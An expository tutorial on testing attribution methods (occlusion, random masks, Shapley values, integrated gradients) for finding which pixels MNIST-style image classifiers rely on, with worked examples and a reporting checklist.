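# Evaluating attribution methods for finding the features image classifiers use

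## Attribution maps, and what it means for a classifier to use a feature

An attribution map is an array with one number for each pixel of an image. Each number is meant to measure how much its pixel contributed to a score that an image classifier gave the image. People make these maps because they can't tell from accuracy alone what a classifier depends on. A network may label a photograph "horse" because of the horse or because of a watermark that happens to appear in photographs of horses, and its test results look the same either way as long as the test photographs also have the watermark.

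Dozens of methods produce these maps, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Anyone relying on a map therefore has to evaluate the method behind it on cases where the right answer is known. Most of those cases come from small classifiers of digits and simple shapes.

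### A small classifier and its scores

MNIST is a 1990s dataset of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so it can be written as a list of 784 brightness values. *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (Hajnal, 2026) gives the best published accuracy as 99.91%, from an ensemble of networks.

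Many small classifiers for these images follow LeNet-5, a design from 1998. The version in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) has two convolutional layers followed by three dense ones. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across the image and records, at each position, how strongly the patch underneath matches each grid. A pooling step then averages neighbouring responses, which shrinks the array. A dense layer takes weighted sums of everything the previous layer produced. The final layer puts out ten numbers, one per digit, and these are the scores (also called logits). The softmax function turns the scores $S_0, \dots, S_9$ into probabilities:

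$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Attribution usually explains a class's score rather than its probability, because the probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. Suppose an image gets a score of 9 for "3", a score of 4 for "8", and negligible scores for the other digits. The probability of "3" is then about 0.993. If some pixel raises the score for "8" from 4 to 6, the probability of "3" falls to 0.953, even though the score for "3" is unchanged. A map of the probability would mark that pixel as evidence against "3", while a map of the score for "3" would leave it blank.

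A network of this size has roughly 60,000 weights and trains in minutes on an ordinary computer. An experimenter can train it fifty times from different random starts, retrain it with some part of every image blacked out, or rerun it once for each of the 784 pixels. The images are also simple enough to make or alter as an experiment requires. For example, one line of code can draw a square in the corner of every "7". With photographs and large networks, all of this is slow or impossible.

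### From the gradient to a map

The gradient of a score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets brighter, with the other pixels held fixed. If raising a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 moves the score for "3" from 9.00 to 9.02, the gradient there is about 2. Backpropagation, also used to train the network, computes all 784 gradients in one backward pass.

A gradient describes sensitivity, which differs from contribution. Take a score $S = 2x_1 + 10x_2$ and an image in which the first pixel is fully white ($x_1 = 1$) and the second nearly black ($x_2 = 0.1$). The gradients are 2 and 10, so the score is five times as sensitive to the second pixel. But compared with an all-black image, the first pixel added 2 to the score and the second added 1. The black image is the baseline, the pixel value or whole image that stands for "feature absent". A different baseline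 would give different contributions, and Sarpong and Commey's central claim is that every attribution method involves choices of this kind.

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the definition that most later work shares. For an input $x = [x_1, \dots, x_N]$ and a chosen class $c$, an attribution method returns $R^c = [R^c_1, \dots, R^c_N]$, the contribution of each input feature to the class's score $S_c$. These numbers, arranged in the shape of the image, form the attribution map. By convention, red marks pixels that raised the score and blue marks pixels that lowered it.

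Each map is for one image and one class. Suppose a network recognized digits roughly as people do, and we gave it an image of an 8. The strokes on the left that close the two loops would be red in the map for the "8" score and blue in the map for the "3" score, because they stop the figure from being a 3. Some methods discard the sign. The original saliency map takes the absolute value of the gradient, so it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Ancona and colleagues left it out of their comparison for this reason.

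### Three questions inside "which pixels mattered?"

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) observe in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that attribution has no agreed definition. Part of the problem is that saying a feature "mattered" can mean several things. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) make these meanings precise by defining what it would take for a feature *not* to matter.

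Pixel $j$ is functionally irrelevant if changing it never changes the output, meaning that $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$ for some function $g$ of the other pixels and every possible input $x$. Weaker versions require this only in a neighbourhood of one image, or require only that the gradient with respect to the pixel be zero at that image. Global irrelevance implies both weaker kinds, but neither implies global irrelevance, so a zero gradient at one image does not show that the network ignores the pixel. None of these definitions depends on labels or the data distribution.

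Whether a pixel carries information about the label depends on the data, not on the network. Pixel $X_j$ is marginally irrelevant if its mutual information with the label is zero, $I(X_j; Y) = 0$, so that seeing the pixel alone never changes the probability of any digit. It is conditionally irrelevant if $I(X_j; Y \mid X_{-j}) = 0$, so that it adds no information once the other pixels are known. A pixel can be marginally irrelevant but conditionally relevant. For example, suppose two pixels light up independently, each with probability one half, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is lit and 0 otherwise. Neither pixel alone gives any information about the label, but together they determine it. A suppressor, an input that is uninformative by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another input, is also marginally irrelevant but conditionally relevant.

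*Does prediction get worse without the pixel?* Let $R^*$ be the lowest expected loss that any function in a given class can reach, such as the class of functions a network can compute with different weights. Let $R^*_{-j}$ be the lowest that functions in the class can reach if they ignore pixel $j$. The pixel is irrelevant in this sense if $R^*_{-j} - R^* = 0$. Measuring this difference requires retraining without the pixel. Blanking the pixel and rerunning the original network does not measure it, because that network was trained with the pixel present.

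Whether a classifier uses a pixel can depend on the definition of "use", even when there are only two identical pixels. Suppose both are white in every image of class 1 and black in every image of class 0. Raskutti and colleagues consider the function $f = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$, whose output changes with pixel 2. Pixel 2 also predicts the label perfectly on its own, but dropping it loses no information about the label because pixel 1 holds the same information.

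Now add two rival functions that make exactly the same predictions on every image in the dataset:

| Function | Score when both pixels are white | Score after pixel 2 turns black | Contribution of pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$ | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $2x_1 - x_2$ | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The information in pixel 2 and how much performance drops without it are the same in all three rows, because they depend on the data and the class of functions. But the pixel's contribution is positive, zero or negative depending on which function training happened to produce. Test accuracy can't distinguish the three functions, because they differ only on images with one white pixel and one black pixel, and the dataset has no such images.

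Strokes in real digits are several pixels wide, so it is common for neighbouring pixels to be nearly identical. Raskutti and colleagues simulated this with pairs of almost identical features that were both inputs to the true function. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients on the way from a baseline to the image, gave high importance to both features in each pair. A method that refits the model without one feature at a time gave little importance to either, because the refitted model could use the other feature in the pair instead. Both results are correct because the two methods measure different things.

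MNIST also contains the opposite case. The top-left corner pixel is black in every image, so it carries no information, but turning it white will still usually change a trained network's scores.

The functional question is the right one for a claim about what a classifier *uses*, because a network uses a feature if changing that feature, with the rest of the image held fixed, changes the score. Occlusion tests this directly by replacing part of an image and recording the change in the score. Integrated gradients also works on the fixed network, and Raskutti and colleagues class it as functional, including in their MNIST case study. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right question depends on the application, using credit scoring and biological discovery as examples. An applicant refused a loan needs to know what the model did, whereas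 a biologist looking for genes wants to learn about the data and may not care how the model behaves.

### Two kinds of known answer

Testing an attribution method requires a ground truth, meaning the set of pixels, or the exact contributions, that a correct map should show. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two kinds of ground truth that are easily confused. The first depends on how the data were made. If the experimenter draws a square in every image of class A and a circle in every image of class B, the ground truth is the square or the circle. The second depends on what the trained network does, so the ground truth is whatever changes the score, whether or not it is sensible. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure this by removing a part $S_j$ of the image and recording the change in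 score, $g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$.

From the data alone, we can only guess which features a network uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) ask whether a network that tells squares from circles uses the entire square, its straight sides or only its corners, any of which would give perfect accuracy. They also trained a network on images with one object in the centre and another at the edge. One class had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the other had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The network reached 100% accuracy. It still scored 100% when shown only the edge objects, but scored 50%, the same as guessing, when shown only the central ones, so it had ignored the largest object in each image.

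Mass accuracy is the share of a map's total attribution that falls on the known answer. If a test counts both objects as the known answer, a correct map, which puts all its attribution on the edge object, has a mass accuracy of 100%, but so does a false map that puts it all on the central object. If the test also rewards covering more of the known answer, the false map scores higher. For example, if the central object covers 80 pixels and the edge object 20, the false map covers 80% of the known answer and the correct map covers 20%.

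The experiment used a single training image per class, so training did not require the network to learn both objects. A large and varied training set would make it less likely, but not impossible, for a network to ignore one object completely. Careful design can make it clearer which features a network uses. If a planted square is the only thing that separates two classes, accuracy above chance on new images proves that the network uses something in the square, but not which part. Zhang and colleagues set the network's weights by hand, so they know which features it uses, but they are then testing on a network that was not trained.

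### Why looking at the map does not settle it

People commonly judge an attribution map by looking at whether it highlights the right thing. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* mocks the practice: "These explanations look about right, let's publish the paper already". In one of the chapter's examples, a network classifies a photograph of a dog beside a book as "greyhound", but one method, Grad-CAM, highlights only the book. Either the method failed or the network responded to the book, and we can't tell which by looking at the map.

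A digit classifier need not use the features people use, though it is more tempting to assume so with digits because everybody knows what makes a 4 a 4. Hajnal checked all 45 pairs of digits in the MNIST training set and found that for 38 of them, comparing a weighted sum of the 784 pixel values with a threshold separates the two digits without error. Such a rule does not detect loops or crossbars. The seven exceptions are pairs that people also find similar, among them 3 and 8, and 4 and 9. *Comparing pairs of MNIST digits based on one pixel* (dgrtwo, 2017), a short published script, rates each pixel on how well it tells two digits apart. The makers of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images intended as a harder replacement, used the observation behind the script, that most pairs of digits differ fairly reliably at one pixel, as an argument against MNIST. *Distinguishing pairs of classes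 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with just one pixel* (2021) sets out to measure this claim. All this shows that the data would let a convolutional network learn such rules, but it does not prove that one does.

A classifier could tell zeros from ones by looking only at the centre pixel, which is inked in most ones and blank in most zeros. Given an image of a 1, one attribution method might return a map that traces the whole upright stroke, while another might return a single red dot on the centre pixel. Nearly everyone would prefer the first map, even though the classifier uses only one of the pixels the map highlights. Zhang and colleagues call it confirmation bias when a viewer mistakes a map's agreement with human intuition for agreement with the network.

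Scoring a map numerically is no better than judging it by eye if the score also assumes that the network relies on the object. A popular score checks whether the map's peak falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) uses scores of this kind and acknowledges that a correct map will score poorly if the network relies on the object's surroundings, and that an incorrect map can still fall on the object. Agreement between the network and people about the labels does not solve the problem either. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained models to predict how authentic people find an image. The models predicted the ratings well, but the attribution maps did not identify the cues behind the human judgments, and one family of networks had mostly tracked image quality.

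Visual inspection can reveal that a map is upside down or was computed for the wrong class, but it cannot establish that the map is faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful map as one that marks all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

### The order of work

The first step in an evaluation is to compute a map correctly, by occlusion or by integrated gradients. The next is to choose a baseline. On MNIST, black is both the background and the usual stand-in for "absent", so a black baseline makes it easy to test whether a classifier uses ink but awkward to test whether it uses gaps, which are already black.

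The next step is to test the method on a network and images for which the answer is known. Zhang and colleagues caution that failing on a simple network shows the method doesn't work on networks in general, but passing shows only that it works in that one case. The test must also come before any interpretation, because a researcher who already likes a map will find reasons to excuse the method's failure.

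It makes sense to make a claim about a stroke only after that, for example that the network recognises an 8 by the strokes closing its left side. The map can suggest such a claim, but a separate experiment has to check it. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a mammography study, has a good method for this. To test whether a classifier uses a lesion, it fills the lesion in from the surrounding tissue, records the drop in the score, and subtracts the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. For the 8, one would black out the left strokes and compare the drop with that from blacking out equally large pieces of the other strokes. If the score falls by 7 for the left strokes and by 2 on average for the other pieces, 5 points of the drop come from losing the left side in particular rather than from losing ink in general. The comparison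 pieces have to contain ink, because blacking out background changes nothing and would make every stroke look important.

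## Making an occlusion map

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used occlusion to test whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across each photograph, ran the network at every position, and recorded the probability of the correct class. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. They also recorded the most probable label, which became "tennis ball" when the square hid the face but not the ball.

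In another of their photographs, the network's top convolutional layer responded most strongly to lettering on a car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. It helps to test the output directly because the internal response alone would have suggested the wrong part of the car.

### The procedure

1. Choose the class to explain, and decide whether to read its score or its probability. Run the network on the intact image and note the value.
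2. Choose a patch size and a stride, which is the number of pixels the patch moves between positions.
3. Replace the pixels under the patch with the baseline, for example black.
4. Run the network on the altered image and subtract the new value from the original one. The difference is the drop.
5. Move the patch by one stride and repeat until it has covered the whole image.
6. Give each pixel the average drop of all the patches that contained it.

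With a one-pixel patch there is nothing to average, and the attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$R_i = S(x) - S(x_{[x_i = b]})$$

where $x_{[x_i = b]}$ is the image with pixel $i$ set to the baseline $b$. If covering a pixel lowers the score for "3" from 9 to 6.5, the pixel gets 2.5. If the score rises to 10, the pixel gets −1, because it was evidence against a 3. Ancona and colleagues, who use $b = 0$, point out that this drop equals the pixel's brightness times the average gradient as that pixel alone fades to black.

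An occlusion map takes one run of the classifier for each patch position and one more for the intact image. On a 28 by 28 image, a patch $k$ pixels wide with stride $s$ has $\left(\frac{28-k}{s}+1\right)^2$ positions. With stride 1, one-pixel patches take 785 runs and 5 by 5 patches take 577. Non-overlapping 4 by 4 patches take only 50. Ancona and colleagues report that some methods of this family need hours for a single image on large networks.

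Step 6 has variants. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) averages as above, using 5 by 5 windows with stride 1. Hsu and Li (2023), in *Explainable GeoAI*, instead give each drop to the pixel at the centre of the patch. Both methods make a single important pixel look like a region. Suppose only one pixel in the image matters, and covering it always produces a drop of 4 points. The centre rule gives a flat 5 by 5 block of 4s. Averaging gives a 9 by 9 block that peaks at 4 on that pixel, has 3.2 directly beside it, and fades to 0.16 at the corners.

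An occlusion map can look very different depending on whether it measures drops in score or in probability. For example, a classifier might give an image a score of 12 for "3", 2 for "8", and negligible scores for the other digits. Covering one stroke lowers the score for "3" by 3 points, and covering another lowers it by 8. The probability of "3" starts at 0.99995 and drops by about 0.0009 in the first case and 0.119 in the second. The second stroke therefore looks nearly 140 times as important as the first by probability, but less than three times as important by score. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) mentions another option, the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With two competing classes, the log-odds equal the difference between their scores, so they show what separates a 3 from an 8 and don't level off as the probability approaches 1.

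It is easy to choose one baseline colour and accidentally apply another. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that masking an image after preprocessing makes "zero after preprocessing" the baseline. Code for MNIST often subtracts the mean brightness, about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a zero at that stage is dark grey rather than black. The procedure in *Growing a Neural Network* adds slight noise to normalised pixels and then clips them to between 0 and 1. The clipping has more effect than the noise because it sets every darker-than-average pixel to the mean colour.

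### Redundant strokes and strokes needed together

Let $a$ and $b$ stand for two strokes of a digit, each equal to 1 when the stroke is present and 0 when it is missing. Consider two possible scores:

| Strokes present | $\min(1,\ a+b)$ | $\max(0,\ a+b-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only $a$ | 1 | 0 |
| Only $b$ | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

A network with the score $\min(1, a+b)$ needs only one of the two strokes, while one with the score $\max(0, a+b-1)$ needs both. An image network can compute either score with a single unit of the most common kind, which outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative.

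On an image with both strokes, removing either stroke doesn't change $\min(1, a+b)$, so occlusion gives both strokes 0, although removing both would lower the score by 1. With $\max(0, a+b-1)$, removing either stroke lowers the score by 1, so the attributions add up to 2 for a score of 1. Occlusion therefore misses redundant strokes and double-counts strokes that the network needs together. This means that a blank region in an occlusion map doesn't show that the network ignores the region, and that the drops in score are not shares of the score.

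*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) uses a network like $\min(1, a+b)$ to illustrate saturation, where a score hardly changes with small changes to the input even though the feature matters. The gradient is also zero in this case, so switching from occlusion to a plain gradient map would not help. Covering strokes in pairs does help, but it takes 45 extra runs for a digit cut into ten strokes.

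Hsu and Li report what looks like the same problem in a real network. They trained a classifier on 826 images of terrain features such as volcanoes and river bends, and slid a black patch across the images. In 73 images with several objects of the same class, occlusion highlighted more than one object only 30% of the time. In 214 images of an object with several prominent parts, it highlighted more than one part 31% of the time. The corresponding figures for integrated gradients were 79% and 89%. Their explanation is that one volcano is enough to saturate the output, so hiding another changes nothing.

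That explanation is plausible, but the percentages are not error rates, because nobody knew which volcanoes the network used, and it may have used only one. Hsu and Li also used probabilities rather than scores. The probabilities were 1.00 in their example images, so the softmax alone could have hidden the effect of a second volcano even if the score had fallen. Repeating the count with scores would distinguish these possibilities.

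### What patch size does to the map

Neighbouring pixels in a single stroke can also be redundant. For a stroke three pixels wide, a score of $\min(1, \frac{x_1+x_2+x_3}{2})$ reaches its maximum when two of the three pixels are white. Covering one pixel doesn't change the score, covering two lowers it by ½, and covering all three lowers it by 1. A map made by covering one pixel at a time would therefore leave out the stroke, even though the whole score depends on it.

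Ancona and colleagues show the effect on a photograph, where the map concentrates on the main subject only when the patches are large. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) explains that in images of tissue, large masks may remove several features at once, while small ones amplify noise and give unstable estimates.

Large patches can also put importance in the wrong place. For example, suppose a row of pixels has ink at columns 10 and 16, and the network needs only one of the two. A patch 5 pixels wide never covers both, so the map is blank. A patch 9 pixels wide covers both when it is centred on column 12, 13 or 14. If each drop in the network's score is assigned to the patch's centre pixel, the map marks only pixels in the black gap between them. If each pixel instead gets the average drop over all the patches that cover it, every column from 10 to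 16 gets ⅓ of the full drop, so the gap looks as important as the ink.

No single patch size is correct, so it is sensible to make the map at several sizes, from one pixel to somewhat more than a stroke's width, and to be suspicious of features that appear at only one size. If the strokes are known in advance, it is better to cover each one exactly with a mask of its own shape. The drop then measures the effect of covering that stroke alone.

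### When the patch itself becomes a feature

Covering pixels with a grey square can also add edges to the image, and digit networks respond to edges. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour outputs 0 across an empty black background. Placing a 5 by 5 patch with brightness 0.5 there makes the filter output 0.5 at five positions along the patch's left side, as it would for a faint vertical stroke. The score may then change because the network responds to the patch as if it were a stroke, even though the patch covers only background.

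A black patch adds no edges to a black background, but it can cut a stroke in two and create new stroke ends. Covering the left side of an 8 may leave a fairly good 3, which is a legitimate effect. A half-erased 8 that resembles no digit is harder to interpret, because the training data contained nothing like it.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how severe this problem can be. They blacked out 16 by 16 pixel patches in photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. As they blacked out more patches, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which suggests that it was classifying the pattern of black squares. Predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of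 the new predictions had little to do with the photograph.

The maps also depended on the fill colour. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, which switches image regions off in many combinations and fits a weighted sum to the results. They ran it with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed barely more than random ones did.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to digits. One 5 by 5 patch covers about 3% of an MNIST image, much less than Jain and colleagues altered, and a stray pattern has only ten classes to resemble, compared with a thousand for photographs. But digits are simple shapes, so the edge of a square patch looks more like part of a 7 than like part of a dog.

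Jain and colleagues found that training with half the patches removed at random greatly reduced the problem, but the map then explains the retrained network, not the original classifier. They also tested vision transformers, which process an image as a set of separate pieces and can leave some out. Their predictions changed much less, but a convolutional digit classifier can't leave out pieces of an image this way.

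One quick check is to put the patch on an empty part of the image. If a grey patch in a blank corner lowers the score by 1.5, drops of that size elsewhere are weak evidence that the covered region matters. The check is useless for a black patch on a black background, because the patch changes nothing. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* that occlusion underestimates the importance of pixels already at the mask value. With black patches, those pixels include the gap on the left side of a 3.

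Recording all ten scores at every position is also worthwhile, since the network computes them anyway. If the score for "8" drops and the score for "3" rises, the patch has probably hidden the ink that distinguishes an 8 from a 3. If all ten scores fall together, or if the score for "1" rises wherever the patch has a vertical edge, the patch itself is more likely to be the cause than the missing ink.

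### Random masks

Covert and colleagues describe 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which model output they use, and how they summarise the results. Occlusion removes one feature at a time from the full image. Other methods remove many at once, which reveals redundant strokes.

RISE, the method of Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hides random parts of the image thousands of times. The importance of a pixel is the average output over the masks that leave the pixel visible:

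$$R_i = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x \odot M) \mid M_i = 1\right]$$

Here $M$ is a mask with 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones, and $\odot$ multiplies it with the image pixel by pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid masking each pixel independently, partly because small, scattered changes can change the output abruptly. They draw a coarse 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to avoid sharp edges, and shift it by a random amount. For an MNIST image, each grid cell would cover 4 by 4 pixels. The random shift would come from enlarging the grid to 32 by 32 and cutting out a 28 by 28 piece at random.

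Suppose RISE is applied to the two strokes, with each mask keeping each stroke with probability ½. For $\min(1, a+b)$, the average score over masks that keep $a$ is 1. For $\max(0, a+b-1)$ it is ½, because $b$ survives in half of those masks. A pixel that the network ignores gets the average over all masks, which is ¾ for the first function and ¼ for the second, so each stroke scores ¼ above the ignored pixels in both cases. RISE therefore finds the redundant strokes, but a high value in its map can only be interpreted by comparing it with the value of an irrelevant pixel.

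The result also depends on the proportion of the image that stays visible. If each stroke is kept with probability $p$, the average score with $a$ minus the average score without it is $1-p$ for $\min(1, a+b)$ and $p$ for $\max(0, a+b-1)$. At $p = 0.5$, both differences are 0.5. At $p = 0.9$, they are 0.1 and 0.9, close to occlusion's 0 and 1, because few masks remove both strokes.

Using random masks adds random error to the map. If the score has a standard deviation of 2 across masks, a pixel visible in half of 4,000 masks has a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{2000} \approx 0.045$. With 100 masks it is about 0.28, which is enough to create false spots in the background. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and still got some noisy maps. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) also uses 4,000 masks, with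 an 8 by 8 grid. Smooth masks soften the edges, but each one still hides about half the image, so the unfamiliar-image problem is worse than with a single small patch.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the players are pixels or strokes. Start from a blank image and add the strokes one at a time, recording how much each one changes the score when it arrives. Then average over every possible order:

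$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

In this formula, $d$ is the number of strokes, $P_i^\pi$ is the set of strokes that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$, and $v(P)$ is the score with only the strokes in $P$ visible. The values always add up to the score of the full image minus the score of the blank image.

With $\min(1, a+b)$, the first stroke added raises the output by 1 and the second leaves it unchanged. With $\max(0, a+b-1)$, only the second stroke raises the output, again by 1. Averaged over the two possible orders, each stroke scores ½ under both functions. The scores now sum to the output, which occlusion's did not, but they no longer distinguish a network that needs only one of the strokes from one that needs both.

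An interaction term measures that difference using the same four scores: $v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\varnothing)$. A negative result means the strokes are redundant, and a positive one means the network relies on them in combination. Sarpong and Commey describe an index that uses such differences to extend Shapley values to groups of features.

| Measurement for stroke $a$ ($b$ gets the same) | $\min(1,\ a+b)$ | $\max(0,\ a+b-1)$ |
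|---|---|---|
| Remove $a$ from the full image (occlusion) | 0 | 1 |
| Add $a$ to the blank image | 1 | 0 |
| Random masks with $p = ½$, kept minus removed | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction of $a$ and $b$ | −1 | 1 |

Occlusion measures a stroke's contribution only when it is added last, while the Shapley value averages its contribution over every order. For the two-stroke functions, occlusion gives 0 or 1 where the Shapley value is ½. This difference comes from the function, so it remains even when the strokes occur independently across the dataset. That contradicts Sarpong and Commey's claim that occlusion is an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value when the features inside the patch are independent of those outside.

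Exact Shapley values for 784 pixels would need $2^{784}$ runs of the network, or about $10^{236}$. Even 64 image segments have more than $10^{19}$ possible masks, as Fel and colleagues note. Sixteen blocks of 7 by 7 pixels need only 65,536 runs, which is practical for a small network, but the blocks are much coarser than strokes. Shapley values can also be estimated by erasing blocks in randomly sampled orders. With 49 blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, 100 orders take about 4,900 runs. Most of those runs use heavily erased digits, so Shapley values depend even more than occlusion does on how the network treats images unlike its training data.

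### Settings to report and signs of a bad choice

Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist that includes most of the settings below. It also covers whether the map is signed, clipped or rescaled, which is easy to forget because plotting software often rescales by default.

| Setting to report | Symptom of a bad choice | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Class, and score or probability | Nearly blank maps for confident predictions | Read the score |
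| Patch size and stride | Isolated specks, or a peak in the gap between strokes | Repeat at several sizes, or mask whole strokes |
| Baseline, and whether the patch goes on before or after preprocessing | The score changes when the patch covers empty background | Inspect the altered image as the network receives it |
| Rule for combining overlapping patches | Importance fades towards the image border | Divide by the number of patches that contained each pixel |
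| For random methods: mask grid, share kept, number of masks or orders, random seed | Two runs with different seeds give different maps | Draw more samples |
| Sign and colour scale | Drops of 0.01 look as dramatic as drops of 5 | Use one scale for all the maps and print it |

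## Making an integrated gradients map, and its gradient relatives

The plain gradient map is the quickest to make. Each pixel's value is the gradient of the chosen score with respect to that pixel, and computing the whole map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The method also doesn't cover any of the image with a patch, whose edges could look like strokes.

Plain gradients fail under saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-pixel example, $S = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ is the common unit from the previous section. The score rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ does, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the map leaves the pixel blank although the whole score came from it.

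Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, $R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$. This turns a sensitivity into an amount of score, and for a purely linear score it is exactly the pixel's contribution. It doesn't fix saturation, because a zero gradient stays zero after the multiplication. The attribution can also jump when the input barely changes. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* describes a unit that outputs $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$. When $x$ goes from 9.99 to 10.01, the output rises from 0 to only 0.01, but the attribution rises from 0 to 10.01.

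When both strokes are present in the two-stroke functions from the previous section, gradient times input gives each stroke 0 under $\min(1, a+b)$ and 1 under $\max(0, a+b-1)$. Occlusion gave the same values, so gradient times input has the same two faults.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients gets around saturation by looking at the gradient on the way to the image as well as at the image itself. With $b$ as the baseline, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

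$$R_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(b + \alpha (x - b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The network's input is the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the image at $\alpha = 1$. With a black baseline, the points in between are dimmer copies of the same digit. In the one-pixel example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole score.

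A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

$$R_i \approx (x_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial S\big(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

In practice the work goes as follows.

1. Choose the class, and note its score for the image and for the baseline.
2. Make $m$ images at equal intervals between the baseline and the image.
3. Compute the gradient of the score at each of them.
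4. Average the gradients pixel by pixel and multiply by each pixel's difference from the baseline.
5. Add up all the attributions and compare the total with the difference between the two scores.

Fifty steps take 50 forward and backward passes, far fewer than the 785 runs of one-pixel occlusion.

For the two-stroke functions, $a$ and $b$ both equal $\alpha$ along the path from a blank image, so $a + b$ reaches 1 exactly halfway.

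| Part of the path | Gradient of $\min(1,\ a+b)$ for each stroke | Gradient of $\max(0,\ a+b-1)$ for each stroke |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 1 | 0 |
| Second half | 0 | 1 |
| Average, and so the attribution | ½ | ½ |

Each stroke gets ½ under both functions, so the same map fits two different rules, as it did with Shapley values. If a map puts equal weight on the two loops of an 8, the network may need both loops, or either one may be enough. Distinguishing these cases requires another measurement, such as running the network with one loop covered.

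The gradients from step 3 also hint at which of the two functions applies, and saving them takes no extra computation. They are large early on the path under the first function and late under the second. Late gradients aren't conclusive, though, because a single stroke that has to pass a brightness threshold also produces them.

### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the method from axioms, meaning properties that any attribution method ought to have. They thought that experiments could not tell a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network. In plain words, the main axioms are these:

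- **Sensitivity.** If the image and the baseline differ in one pixel and their scores differ, that pixel gets a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients break this rule in the one-pixel example above.
- **Dummy.** A pixel that the score never depends on gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance.** If two networks give the same output for every possible input, they get the same maps, however their weights differ.
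- **Linearity.** If a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps.
- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the score of the image minus the score of the baseline.
- **Symmetry.** Two pixels that are interchangeable in the function, and have equal values in the image and in the baseline, get equal attributions.

To see what makes a digit classifier prefer "8" to "3", one can subtract the map for "3" from the map for "8". By linearity, the result is exactly the map of the difference between the two scores.

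The 2017 paper also claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness from four different sets of axioms. The 2017 paper itself noted that averaging over several paths gives other methods that satisfy its axioms, including the Shapley value.

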